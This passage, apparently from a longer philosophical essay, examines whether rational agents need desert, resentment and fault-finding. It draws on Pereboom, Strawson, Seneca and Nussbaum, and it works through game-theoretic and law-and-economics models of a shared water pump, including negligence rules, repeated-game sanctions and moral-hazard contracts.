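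This is a good defence of the claim that Ben has guidance control, but Levy's worry is about fairness. Suppose Ann finds it easy to keep promises and Ben finds it hard, though not impossible, and neither did anything to cause this. If Ben suffers for breaking his promise and Ann never has to, the difference is partly due to luck. A defender of desert has to say that this is fair anyway because Ben was able to keep the promise. That is plausible if the penalty is an angry word, but less plausible if it is years in prison.

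### What would survive

Even if all three arguments succeeded, Ben would still have caused the breakdown by leaving the pump unchecked. His action would still have been harmful, and Ann could learn something about his priorities from it.

Whether it would still be *wrong* is a little less clear. If Ben could not have got up, it may not be true that he ought to have. Pereboom replies that we can use "ought" to recommend the better action without implying that Ben could have taken it then. Ann can therefore say that Ben had a better choice available, in the ordinary sense that nobody had locked him in the house, and urge him to make it next time.

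Finding fault mostly doesn't rest on a mistake either. Ben understood his promise, nobody forced him to break it, and he cared more about staying in bed than about keeping it. He therefore had none of the usual excuses, and that is true no matter who or what made him like that. A sceptic would deny only that this is a reason for him to suffer.

Resentment is more vulnerable, because on Rosen's account it would always be mistaken. P. F. Strawson, however, denied that a theoretical conviction about determinism could or should make us give it up. Retributive punishment, which aims to give wrongdoers the suffering they deserve, would lose its justification.

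A perfectly rational agent might remain uncertain whether anyone has basic desert, but it would not then be free to punish people as though they did. Benjamin Vilhauer argues that because retribution does serious harm, those who inflict it must show beyond reasonable doubt that the people they punish are responsible, much as a court must show that a defendant committed the crime. On this view, the sceptics' arguments can undermine retribution without being conclusive.

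### Sanctions without desert

Pereboom would keep much of ordinary blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility, he thinks we can confront wrongdoers to protect potential victims, repair relationships and help the wrongdoers improve. Ann could tell Ben that he had let her down, ask why, and ask him to commit to doing better. She would be giving him reasons to change, and would not have to think that he deserved to feel bad.

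Pereboom compares detaining dangerous criminals to quarantine. People who carry a deadly infection may have done nothing to deserve losing their freedom, but others may still confine them in self-defence. The same right would allow a state to detain a violent offender who was not responsible in the basic sense. But just as doctors may not make quarantine harsher than necessary, the state would have to choose the least harmful measure that kept people safe, treat offenders well and release them once they were no longer dangerous.

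Caruso developed this into the public health-quarantine model. Public health agencies try to prevent epidemics so that fewer people need to be quarantined, and he thinks criminal justice should similarly focus on the causes of crime, such as poverty, abuse and untreated mental illness. For Ben, this might mean giving him an alarm clock before considering a fine.

One objection is that quarantine does not require a crime. If danger justifies detention, the state could apparently lock up people who have never hurt anyone. Pereboom and Caruso can answer that predictions of violence are unreliable and that detention is a serious harm, so the state would rarely be justified in acting on a prediction alone. Their view might still allow the state to detain an innocent person whose future violence was nearly certain, but most people would already accept quarantine for someone who was nearly certain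 to spread a deadly disease.

Saul Smilansky objects that sceptics would owe detainees compensation, because on their view nobody deserves to lose his freedom. Prisons would then have to be so pleasant that they stopped deterring anyone, an arrangement he calls "funishment". Sceptics reply that we owe the people we quarantine decent treatment and no unnecessary hardship, but not luxury. That still rules out making prisons harsh simply to frighten others, so sceptics may have to accept less deterrence than a coherent maximiser would choose if it cared only about preventing crime.

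Some opponents find the resulting picture appealing. In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, Fischer calls Pereboom's scepticism very plausible and "even deeply attractive".

### Would people behave worse?

Strawson suggests that it may be a good thing that people cannot stop believing in true responsibility. That would not be evidence that the belief is true, but it might give a perfectly rational agent a reason not to spread doubts about it.

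Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler tested a related worry in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008). In their first experiment, 30 students read either a passage claiming that free will is an illusion or a neutral one, then did 20 arithmetic problems. The experimenters told them that, because of a glitch, the answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others. In a second experiment, with 122 students, people who had read statements supporting determinism paid themselves more for supposedly correct answers.

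Later attempts to repeat this mostly failed. The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated many published psychology experiments, reran the first study with 58 participants and found no significant difference. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five studies, with between 162 and 982 participants each, for *Does Encouraging a Belief in Determinism Increase Cheating?* (2020). They had trouble even changing people's beliefs about free will reliably, and largely failed to reproduce the effect on cheating.

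Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, then combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022). On average, reading texts against free will reduced people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations and increased their belief in determinism by 0.17. After correcting for small samples and publication bias, they found little evidence that the texts affected behavior or other attitudes.

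These experiments give little support to the fear that doubts about free will make people cheat. But they lowered belief in free will only slightly, and usually measured the effects soon afterwards. They also concerned free will in general, and someone can doubt that anyone deserves to suffer without doubting that people make choices. We can learn very little from an hour-long experiment about whether a society that had abandoned basic desert for a generation would behave better or worse than ours.

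## Would a rational agent give up resentment?

If the sceptics are right about desert, and Rosen is right that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, an agent that made no mistakes would resent nobody. P. F. Strawson thought that people who argue this way misunderstand the place of resentment in human life. In "Freedom and Resentment" he argued that no general theory about the causes of action could give people a reason to stop resenting one another. But his argument depends heavily on human nature, so it may not hold for an agent with a different nature.

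### The optimist and the pessimist

Strawson starts from a quarrel between optimists and pessimists. Optimists, such as Schlick, think that blame and punishment would be justified even if determinism were true, because they would still regulate behavior. Pessimists reply that punishment is just only if Ben really deserves it, and that he cannot deserve it if earlier causes made him stay in bed. In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, McGeer explains that the optimists' position is awkward because they agree that only rational agents who make their own decisions are fit to receive blame, but then recommend managing those agents with rewards and punishments.

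Strawson agreed with the pessimist that the optimist had left something out, but he thought this was the reactive attitudes, not freedom from causes. Ann usually blames Ben because she minds whether he has any regard for her, not as a form of treatment. His broken promise suggests that he has little regard for her.

Strawson called this involvement with other people the participant attitude, and contrasted it with the objective attitude. Someone who takes a wholly objective attitude to Ben may fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but cannot resent him or be grateful to him. She can fight him or negotiate with him, but she can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. People take this attitude to those they exempt and also, for a while, to normal adults, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy or to escape the strains of involvement. Strawson asked whether believing in determinism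 should lead us to take the objective attitude to everyone, all the time.

### Would determinism excuse everyone?

He first argued that determinism does not excuse everybody, because it does not imply that people never know what they are doing or that they only hurt each other by accident. If every injury had such an innocent explanation, the reason would be universal goodwill, not universal causation. Determinism does not exempt everybody either. We exempt people who are abnormal or immature, and it is self-contradictory to suppose that everyone is abnormal. We take the objective attitude to a small child because the child is immature, not because we have concluded that the child's behavior has causes and ours does not.

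*Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel 2022) describes a gap that Rajendra Prasad found in this argument in 1995. Strawson had shown at most that determinism does not make any of the usual excuses or exemptions apply. Determinism might still make resentment inappropriate on its own, just as a mushroom with none of the known poisons might still contain an unknown one. If Strawson assumed that only the usual excuses and exemptions could count against resentment, he was assuming what the pessimist denies.

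Strawson fully accepted the criticism, then gave a more traditional defence. He began by conceding that Ann may blame Ben only if Ben could have acted otherwise. By this he meant that nothing compelled Ben, and that Ben had the means and opportunity to check the pump, knew what he was doing, was aware of the alternative, and chose in the light of his own beliefs and preferences. Strawson thought none of these conditions required Ben's choice to be uncaused. De Mesel also quotes his observation that when someone could easily have helped but didn't, we tend to judge him more harshly if we hear that helping "simply wasn't in his nature".

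This is a reasonable view, but it returns Strawson to the dispute he had seemed to avoid. An incompatibilist will say that his list of conditions is too short. A sceptic could use Brink and Nelkin's requirement of a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, and ask whether Ben had that opportunity.

Strawson's account of exemptions has a similar gap. In *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, Russell objects that Strawson confused being abnormal with lacking an ability. Not everyone can be shorter than average, but everyone could be too short to reach a certain shelf. If we exempt small children because they lack some ability that fair blame requires, everyone else might lack it too. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020) interprets Strawson more favourably, as holding that what people demand of one another adjusts to what ordinary people can do. A community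 in which nobody could reach the shelf would put up a lower one. This explains why people would continue to make demands of each other, but Russell can still ask whether it is fair to resent those who fail to meet them.

Gary Watson raised a different problem about exemptions in 1987. Strawson seems to exempt anyone who cannot take part in ordinary moral relationships. Robert H. Wallace finds this disturbing because it would let extremely evil people off *because* they are so evil. Watson's example was Robert Harris, who murdered two boys in California in 1978. People are furious about Harris's crimes, but those who learn about his brutal childhood often feel less sure of their anger. They may also suspect that they would have turned out the same. Most of us know very little about the past of the people we resent. A perfectly rational agent with good information would know much more, and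 might have these doubts about nearly everyone.

### Could we stop?

Strawson also thought it "practically inconceivable" that people would abandon the reactive attitudes, even if some theory gave them a reason to, because they are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships and permanent objectivity would isolate them from each other. He compared this commitment to the habit of learning from experience, which nobody chose and nobody could give up. We can criticise particular cases of resentment, just as we can criticise a hasty generalisation, but he thought the practice as a whole neither has nor needs an outside justification.

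Russell replies that even if people will always be liable to resentment, which is plausible, it does not follow that they would go on resenting particular people whatever they came to believe about them. If Ann discovered that somebody was secretly controlling everyone in the village, she would still be capable of resentment, but she might have no reason to resent any of her neighbours. If she could not stop resenting them, this would be a disturbing fact about her and would not show that her resentment was justified.

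In *Freedom and Belief* (1986), Galen Strawson used his father's appeal to human nature against him. He argued that the belief in true responsibility is also natural, and that the reactive attitudes already contain it. If resenting Ben involves seeing him as truly responsible, then pointing to resentment cannot show that we can do without true responsibility. Galen Strawson also doubted that the attitudes are inescapable, since years of Buddhist meditation might weaken them.

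The argument from impossibility fails for an agent that can edit its own dispositions. Suppose Ann can remove her capacity for resentment at will. Strawson said it was useless to ask whether it would be rational for us to do what our nature does not allow, but Ann's nature allows it. She has what he called a "god-like choice". He thought that anyone with this choice should make it by considering the gains and losses to human life, and that whether determinism is true would not matter.

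In a footnote to "Freedom and Resentment", Strawson granted that we might be closer to purely rational if the objective attitude dominated our relations with others, but added that it would not necessarily be rational to *choose* to become more purely rational than we are. His claim was therefore about what people have reason to want, and it is compatible with the view that a perfectly rational agent would feel no resentment at all.

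### Gains and losses

Strawson thought we would lose nearly everything that makes relationships worth having if we gave up resentment. In their introduction to *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, McKenna and Russell add that we have little reason to choose such an impoverished life. Bennett says that nobody can keep these feelings under the constant control of prudence. If we want warmth and spontaneity, we have to accept that we will sometimes get angry when it does no good.

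But this trade-off is partly a result of human limitations, and Ann can choose exactly which feelings to keep. Russell mentions several critics who think that love and friendship are separate from the reactive attitudes. If they are right, she could keep both and delete only her resentment. Strawson would object that the attitudes belong together. He thought that someone who had resentment but no indignation or guilt, or the reverse, would be "a moral idiot or a saint". But he described the attitudes as *humanly* connected, which leaves open whether they must go together in another kind of agent.

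A rational agent that keeps gratitude probably also needs some response to ill will. Ann can be grateful for Ben's kindness only if it matters to her whether he wishes her well. If that matters to her, she can hardly be indifferent when he wishes her ill. It is less clear that her response has to be an angry one.

The result also depends on what the agent cares about. A coherent maximiser that only wants water loses nothing by taking the objective attitude to everyone. A fully reasons-responsive agent may value friendship a great deal, but it has to ask whether resentment is accurate as well as beneficial. If Rosen is right and Ann is convinced that Ben doesn't deserve to suffer, making herself resent him for the benefits would give her an attitude that conflicts with her own beliefs.

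### The Stoic sage

A much older tradition holds that a wise person feels no resentment. The Roman Stoic Seneca defended this view in the first century in "On Anger". He distinguished anger from the involuntary jolt that even a wise person feels when insulted. The jolt becomes anger only when we accept the judgment that someone has wronged us and that we ought to take revenge, so an agent that never accepted this judgment would never be angry.

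Several of Seneca's arguments concern faults that a perfectly rational agent would not have. He compared angry people to someone who has jumped off a cliff and can no longer stop, but an agent with perfect self-control could stop. He also urged us to be lenient because none of us is innocent. *Blame's Topography* (Reis-Dennis, 2025) gives a modern example, in which a newly married couple each put off writing their share of the thank-you notes. The husband can judge that they have both behaved badly, but he would misrepresent the situation if he looked down on his wife with righteous indignation. A faultless agent would have no such failing to be embarrassed about, although it might remember, as people do when they read about Harris, that it was lucky to have a good character.

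Seneca's argument that anger is unnecessary applies much better. A good man will defend his father from an attacker because it is right, and doesn't need to be enraged to do it. A good judge likewise punishes without anger, as a doctor prescribes unpleasant medicine. An agent that always responds to reasons would not need a feeling to make it act. This shows that Ann could do without anger, but not that her anger would be mistaken. Few people who depend on a pump would accept the Stoics' argument that it would be mistaken, because it relies on the doctrine that virtue is the only good, so that Ben does Ann no real harm by taking her water.

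Epictetus, a later Stoic, went further. In his *Handbook* he wrote that uneducated people blame others when things go badly for them, those who have begun their education blame themselves, and those who have completed it blame neither. When a thief took his iron lamp, he told himself that he would get a clay one. He thought that thieves are mistaken about what is good, and that we should no more be angry with them than with the blind. If this is true of all wrongdoers, we have no grounds even to find fault. But Ben's case does not seem much like blindness, because he knew that he had promised to check the pump and preferred to stay in bed.

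Seneca's doctor also closely resembles someone taking the objective attitude. A defender of Strawson could object that the sage is kind to Ben but does not take him seriously, because we expect explanations and apologies from a friend but not from a patient.

### Payback and status

Martha Nussbaum argued against anger in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) without claiming that Ben's victims lose nothing of value. She thinks that ordinary anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that this wish makes sense in only two ways, both bad. In the first, Ann imagines that hurting Ben will somehow make up for what he did, which Nussbaum calls "magical thinking" (quoted in Thomason's review of the book). If Ben has sold the pump's spare parts, breaking his cart will not bring them back.

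Alternatively, Ann may think that Ben has lowered her status and that humiliating him would raise it again. This could work, but Nussbaum calls it narcissistic because it turns every injury into a question about Ann's rank. The only anger she fully approves of is Transition-Anger, the thought that something is outrageous and that somebody must do something about it. Philosophy Now's *Anger and Forgiveness by Martha Nussbaum* explains that she still accepts punishment as a deterrent, but not as payback.

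According to Boston Review's *Anger and the Politics of the Oppressed*, she also grants that oppressed people's anger has uses, since it signals that they recognise the wrong and can motivate them to protest. *Nussbaum's revised view of anger* (2019) quotes her asking whether someone who never got angry would be "not quite fully human". She was discussing a Philip Roth character whom readers like better for briefly losing his temper. But a perfectly rational agent need not be fully human, and she still considers the wish for payback futile.

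Her criticism of status is less convincing. Reis-Dennis thinks that wrongdoers act as if they were above the rules and treat their victims as unworthy of respect, and that resentment is a drive to restore the balance. Someone who wants to be Ben's equal again is not being narcissistic, and she need not bring him down. Reis-Dennis allows that resentment may aim at raising the victim instead, and an apology and the return of the money might achieve this without making Ben suffer for its own sake.

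New Rambler Review's *Forgive and Forget* offers the stranger reply that anger is itself the payback, rather than a desire for it. By hurting the wrongdoer in return, the victim gives up some of her moral superiority, which puts the two back on the same level. If so, a perfectly rational agent has a reason to avoid anger, since the agent would be restoring equality by behaving worse.

### Sadness instead of anger

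R. Jay Wallace defends resentment by arguing that nothing else can express our commitment to moral standards in the same way. Menges (2014) replies in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame* that sadness can express this commitment too. If a friend repeats something you told her in confidence, your sadness shows that you care about trust between friends, just as resentment would.

Wallace responds that sadness is not specifically about wrongs, since someone can be sad about a broken clock, whereas resentment represents another person as having failed to treat you as a valuable relationship requires. Menges thinks this comparison is unfair because people can also be angry about all sorts of things, and resentment is the particular kind of anger that responds to being wronged. He therefore compares resentment with what he calls self-wronged sadness, which represents a loss that consists in someone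 having wronged you. A similar sadness on behalf of other people corresponds to indignation. English has no words for these feelings, but Menges points out that English speakers probably felt schadenfreude before they borrowed a word for it.

One might doubt that this is a distinct emotion. You can be sad that your country did badly at the Olympics, but presumably sports-loss sadness is not a special emotion. Menges appeals to a theory that distinguishes emotions by what reliably causes them. He may not need it, because his argument works as long as people can be sad about a wrong *as* a wrong, whatever we call the feeling.

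A more serious worry is that sadness does not condemn anyone. Menges replies that the condemnation in resentment comes from the judgment it contains, not from the anger. A father can be angry with a baby who cries all night without thinking that the baby has done wrong. Sadness about a wrong contains the same negative judgment as resentment but lacks the urge to confront the wrongdoer and make him feel bad. That urge is the part of blame that its critics consider harmful, so a defender of blame cannot assume that it is valuable. Someone with good reason to confront a wrongdoer can also do so without anger.

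Menges concludes only that we *might* be able to replace blame without losing anything valuable, and leaves open whether we should try. The case for replacing blame is stronger for an agent that can choose its feelings and is uncertain about desert. Sadness about what Ben did is accurate if he wronged Ann and she lost something by it, while resentment may be accurate only if he also deserves to suffer.

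Watson's discussion of Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King suggests that giving up resentment need not mean treating people as patients. He described them as confronting their oppressors with what they had done, and demanding better treatment, with little or no malice. Prospect's *Anger and Forgiveness* reports that Nussbaum similarly sees King's speeches as impassioned but free of the wish to make wrongdoers suffer. The example matters even if both men felt some anger. They addressed their opponents as people who could understand a moral demand and meet it, which Strawson thought the objective attitude ruled out.

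Ann can do this with Ben. She can tell him that he wronged her by selling the parts, ask him to explain himself and insist that he give back the money. An ordinary man might take her calm to mean that she did not much mind. A perfectly rational Ben would need good evidence that she minded, but that evidence would not have to be her anger.

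## Would self-interested rational agents need to find fault?

Suppose that Ann and Ben are coherent maximisers who care only about their own losses. They feel nothing about each other's conduct and give no weight to a broken promise as a wrong. They could still do something close to finding fault, by working out who departed from an agreed rule and whether that person had an accepted excuse. Economists have found several ways to make such agents cooperate, and some of these require very little investigation of who was at fault.

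### Paying for a check

On her own, Ann skips the check because it costs her 3 and saves her only 2. But it also saves Ben 2, so he would pay her up to 2 to do it, and she would accept anything over 1. If they can make binding agreements at no cost, they will settle on a price between 1 and 2. Ann can pay Ben to check on the same terms, or they can agree that both will check.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people reach the same result whoever is legally liable for the harm. Suppose a court makes Ann pay Ben's loss whenever the pump fails, whatever the reason. A failure now costs her 10, so her own check saves her 0.4 × 10 = 4 and she makes it without being paid. Ben no longer loses anything from a failure, so he has no reason of his own to check. But his check is also worth 4 to Ann, and she will pay him between 3 and 4 for it. Both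 checks still happen, and the only effect of liability is that Ann is poorer and Ben is richer.

Coase also thought economists were wrong to ask which party causes a harm. In an English case from the 1870s, a man's neighbours built a higher wall beside his chimneys and stacked timber on their roof, and his fires then filled his house with smoke. The appeal judges held that he had caused the nuisance himself by lighting the fires. Coase replied that both sides had caused it, since it took both the wall and the fires to create the nuisance. Stopping either side would harm that side, so what matters is which harm is worse. The parties still need to know who holds which rights before they can trade them.

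Fault therefore seems unnecessary when bargaining takes no time or money and everyone keeps their agreements. Coase knew that real bargains take both, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and inspect what the other side does. The contract must also be binding, so that Ann loses out if she takes Ben's money and stays in bed. A court could order her to repay him without resenting her or asking why she stayed in bed, but it would have to know that she did.

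### Paying for negligence

Ann and Ben may have no contract, as most drivers have none with the pedestrians they might hit. In such cases, negligence law makes people pay for the harm they cause only if they took too little care. American courts often define too little care by a formula from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose with nobody on board. According to *Legal Theory*, a Harvard introduction to law and economics, the evidence indicated that an attendant could have saved it. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if B is less than PL.

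The formula gives different answers for the pump depending on whose losses count. Cooter and Porat (2000), in *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?*, point out that courts usually count only the risk to other people. In their example, John's seat belt is broken. Slowing down would cost him 100 in lost time and reduce the risk to himself by 75 and the risk to others by 75. A court would compare 100 with 75 and find him careful enough, although slowing down would reduce the total risk by 150. Ann's check costs 3 and saves Ben 2, so a court that reasoned this way would let her skip it. Cooter and Porat would count the savings to everybody, which makes her negligent because the check saves 4 in total.

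Suppose a court uses this version and can see who checked. Anyone who skips must pay the other's loss if the pump fails. If both skip, each owes the other 5 and the payments cancel. Ann's expected costs are:

| | Ben checks | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann checks** | 3.5 | 3 |
| **Ann skips** | 5 | 4.5 |

If Ben checks and Ann skips, the pump has a one-in-two chance of failing and costing her 10, so her expected cost is 5. If they both check, she pays 3 for the check and has a one-in-ten chance of losing 5, so her expected cost is 3.5. If Ben skips and Ann checks, she pays 3 for the check and he has to cover her loss. Ann therefore does better by checking whether or not Ben checks, and the same is true for Ben.

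Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, first proved the general result, both for accidents that only one side can prevent and for those that both sides can. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, draws the implication that if the court sets the right standard and makes no mistakes, "negligence is never found", because everybody takes enough care to avoid paying damages.

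The court still needs the *ability* to find negligence. Strict liability, which makes people pay for any harm they cause, only requires a court to observe the harm, but it does not work when both sides can take care. If Ann and Ben each had to pay the other's loss after every failure, the payments would cancel and they would skip checking as before. If only Ann had to pay, Ben would stop checking unless she could bargain with him. Shavell notes that any rule that gets both sides to take the right care requires the court to know how much care at least one of them should have taken.

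Negligence in this sense resembles fault, and even allows for some excuses. If Ben is in hospital, he is not negligent, because getting to the pump would cost him far more than the 4 it would save. But to find Ben negligent, the court only compares what he did with a standard, and need not think that he has shown Ann ill will or deserves to suffer.

The standard also leaves out harm that care does not prevent. Shavell points out that careful drivers pay nothing for accidents of this kind, so they drive more than they would if they had to pay. A society of maximisers that penalised only fault would therefore have too many such accidents.

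### The threat to stop

Courts cost money, and Ann and Ben may live too far away from one. If they expect to share the pump indefinitely and can see each other's checks, they don't need a court. Each only needs to threaten to stop checking for good after the first skip, as Ann did when she was looking for a patient partner.

That threat worked on villagers who valued each season's payoff at 0.8 times the previous season's, but not on those who valued it at 0.2 times. If δ stands for this number, the discount factor, always checking is worth 1 / (1 − δ) to Ben and skipping is worth 2. He therefore checks as long as

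1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is believable because once Ann expects Ben to skip forever, skipping is also her best choice. If both are patient enough, neither ever has to carry out the threat.

This is one case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it informally before anyone published a proof. Under this theorem, if the players are patient enough, some set of threats can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that this always holds for two players when they discount future payoffs.

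The theorem also covers unfair arrangements. Suppose Ann checks every season and Ben takes every fourth season off. She averages about 0.5 a season and he about 1.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threat to stop checking sustains this arrangement too, since Ann would rather have 0.5 than nothing. If she takes a season off herself, she breaks the rule and the sanction follows. A coherent maximiser can say that she departed from the arrangement, but nothing in the game makes her departure wrong. Someone who wanted to know whether she was really at fault would have to ask whether she had any reason to respect the arrangement.

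### When only failures are visible

Now suppose that neither can see whether the other checks, only whether the pump fails. It fails half the time if one of them skips and one season in ten when both check, so a failure doesn't prove that either skipped. It also gives no clue about which of them might have.

A court that sees only failures cannot solve this by moving money between them. Skipping saves Ann 3 and raises the chance of a failure by 0.4, so she will check only if a failure costs her at least 3 / 0.4 = 7.5. The same is true for Ben. Together, a failure would have to cost them 15, but it destroys only 10, and money that one pays to the other does not add to the total. Each has to lose another 2.5 in some way that does not benefit the other. (Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982, in "Moral Hazard in Teams".)

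Self-interested rational agents can avoid the need to find fault by giving up some of their future cooperation. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this in cartels, whose members agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm can secretly produce more, and if the price falls, the others cannot tell whether someone cheated or demand was weak. In the model, a low enough price sets off a price war whatever the cause, and the firms cooperate again when it is over.

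Ann and Ben could react to a failure by drawing lots to decide whether to stop checking for good. Let *q* be the probability that a failure ends their cooperation, and let *V* be what the partnership is worth to each of them while it lasts. Their discount factor is 0.9. Each gets 1 this season, and the partnership survives unless the pump fails and the lot goes against them:

V = 1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1q) × V, so V = 1 / (0.1 + 0.09q).

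If Ann skips, she gains 1 now. She also raises the chance of a failure by 0.4, and with it the chance of losing a partnership that will be worth V next season, or 0.9V today. She checks if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

0.4q × 0.9V ≥ 1.

Substituting for V gives 0.36q ≥ 0.1 + 0.09q, so q must be at least 0.1 / 0.27, or about 0.37. With a smaller q they would both skip, and with a larger one they would break up more often than they need to. At that minimum, V is 7.5. Getting 1 every season forever would be worth 10, so they lose a quarter of the value of cooperating, and their average payoff falls from 1 to 0.75.

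More patience would not help. Each of them must lose an extra 2.5 after a failure, and failures happen in a tenth of seasons even though both check, so each loses 0.25 a season on average. This average loss is the same for any discount factor above about 0.77. Below that, even ending the partnership after every failure is too weak a threat. They could also copy the cartels more closely and stop for a fixed time after each failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would have to stop for five seasons, and each would average 0.73.

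### Sanctions without fault

Suppose that the pump fails and the lot goes against them. Ann did not see Ben check, but she knows that he did, because she knows what he could lose from a failure and that he had more to gain by checking. He knows the same about her. They still have to stop, because if they agreed to excuse anyone they believed to be innocent, they would always excuse each other. A failure would then have no further consequences, and both would do better by skipping the check.

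So each of them incurs a sanction that nobody thinks they deserve. The cost works as a sanction even though it follows from the pump's failure and not from anything Ben did, because the prospect of it keeps him from skipping, just as a fine would. Unlike the sheriff who frames an innocent man and needs the public to believe he is guilty, Ann and Ben don't have to deceive anyone, since their scheme works when everyone understands it. They would both agree to it in advance, because 0.75 is better than nothing.

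This separates sanctioning from finding fault more sharply than the negligence rule does. Under that rule, only someone who had skipped would be sanctioned, so no one ever is. Here both of them are eventually sanctioned, although neither ever skips. Their cooperation has a 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037 chance of ending each season, so it lasts 27 seasons on average.

They would nevertheless pay to find out who skipped. If an inspector could establish this after each failure, they could reserve the sanction for anyone who had actually skipped and cooperate forever. That would save them a combined 0.5 a season, and failures happen one season in ten, so they could pay the inspector up to 5 per failure. (They could pay more per inspection if occasional inspections were enough to deter them.) If neither of them ever skipped, the inspector would never find anyone at fault, but the inspections would still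 be useful because they would prevent sanctions on the innocent.

Waiting for more evidence also helps. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that getting information sooner can make cooperation harder when monitoring is imperfect. Suppose Ann and Ben learn about failures only at the end of every second season, and impose a sanction only if the pump failed in both. If both check, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If Ann skips once, it happens with probability 0.05. Ignoring discounting within the two seasons, she must now lose 1 / 0.04 = 25 from the sanction. That is ten times as much as before, so only very patient partners have enough to lose. But they impose it so rarely that her expected loss is 0.25 over the two seasons, half what it was. The delay is essential because if they saw a good first season straight away,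 both could safely skip checking in the second.

They might do better still if failures showed whose job had gone undone. Suppose Ann looks after the seal and Ben looks after the valve. Each part fails in 5% of seasons if its keeper checks it and in 45% if not, and the two never fail together. Ann can then pay Ben 2.5 whenever the seal fails, and he can pay her the same whenever the valve fails. Skipping a check would gain Ann 1 but raise her expected payment to Ben by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, so she has no reason to skip. The payments balance out over time, so Ann and Ben each average the full 1.

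Levine and colleagues (1994) proved more generally, in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, that sufficiently patient players can get almost any outcome the folk theorem allows if, roughly, one player's deviations leave different statistical traces from another's. The original pump fails this condition because a skip by either person leaves the same trace. When the seal breaks, though, Ann pays, and both know that she checked it. They need to know which part broke and whose part it was, but they don't need to believe that anyone was careless.

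### Pay that depends on luck

Employers face a one-sided version of the same problem. Suppose Ann and Ben hire Carl to look after the pump. Checking it costs him 3 and lowers the chance of a failure from 0.5 to 0.1, but they can't see whether he does it. If they pay him a flat wage, he stays at home. To get him to check, they must pay him at least 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 more when the pump works than when it fails. They could pay him 3.75 if it works and charge him 3.75 if it fails. If he checks, he then receives 3 on average, which just covers his cost.

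Carl therefore pays them one season in ten, although all three know that he did his job. If he dislikes risk, they will have to raise his average pay to compensate him. Holmström analysed this trade-off in "Moral Hazard and Observability" (1979) and found that the best contract lets pay vary with results, even though the employer can work out that the worker did what the contract was meant to make him do. The contract sets the heaviest penalties for results that would have been much more likely if the worker had slacked than if he had worked. An employer who was really trying to infer whether he had slacked would make the same comparison.

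Holmström also showed that the contract should use any further information that helps to show how hard the worker tried. Suppose a severe frost breaks every pump in the district, checked or not. Ann and Ben should then not charge Carl, because charging him for a failure that checking could not have prevented would expose him to more risk without giving him any more reason to check. This resembles accepting an excuse, but his innocence is not their reason, since they also know he is innocent when they charge him for other failures.

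### Agreeing to forget it

After a failure, Ann and Ben may both wish to ignore the lot. They know nobody skipped, and each stands to lose a partnership worth 7.5. If Ben suggests that they carry on, Ann has good reason to agree. But if they foresee this conversation, neither will fear a failure, and both will skip from the start. Game theorists call this problem renegotiation. When checks are visible, it also weakens the threat to stop for good, since both would gain by starting again after a single skip.

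When checks are visible, they can solve it by using a sanction that benefits the victim. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied such arrangements in 1989. For example, if Ben skips, he has to check alone the next season while Ann stays in bed, and after that they both check again. With a discount factor of 0.9, skipping gets him 2 now, −1 next season and 1 in every later season, for a total of 2 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.2, compared with 10 for never skipping. He accepts the sanction because refusing only postpones it. Ann gets 2 that season instead of 1, so she will not agree to let him off. But this works only if she knows that Ben skipped.

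If they see only failures, nothing like this can work while both are supposed to check. A failure has to be bad for both Ann and Ben, so both will always want to forget about it. They can avoid the problem by putting one person on duty at a time. Suppose Ann checks alone until the pump gets through a season without failing, and then Ben does the same. The person on duty gets −1 that season and the other gets 2. The pump fails half the time with one check, so both have an even chance of being on duty next season. Being on duty is therefore worse by 3.

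If Ann skips a check while on duty, she gains 1 but raises her probability of having to stay on by 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, her expected loss is 0.4 × 3 × 0.9 = 1.08, so she checks. When the pump fails, she would like to forget it, but Ben would not, because it would then be his turn. Each averages 0.5, but they could get 0.75 if they could be trusted to stop. They would be giving up the difference to have one person answerable for each season. Ann would still have to do another turn after half of her checks, even though Ben would know she had made them.

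Ann and Ben could also bring in someone who gains from the sanction. Each could promise to pay a neighbour 2.5 whenever the pump fails, if a court will enforce the promise. The neighbour would not want to let them off. The payments cost them an average of 0.5 a season in total. They can charge her that much in advance for the right to collect, so each gets the full 1 again, but she now has a reason to break the pump.

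### What only one of them knows

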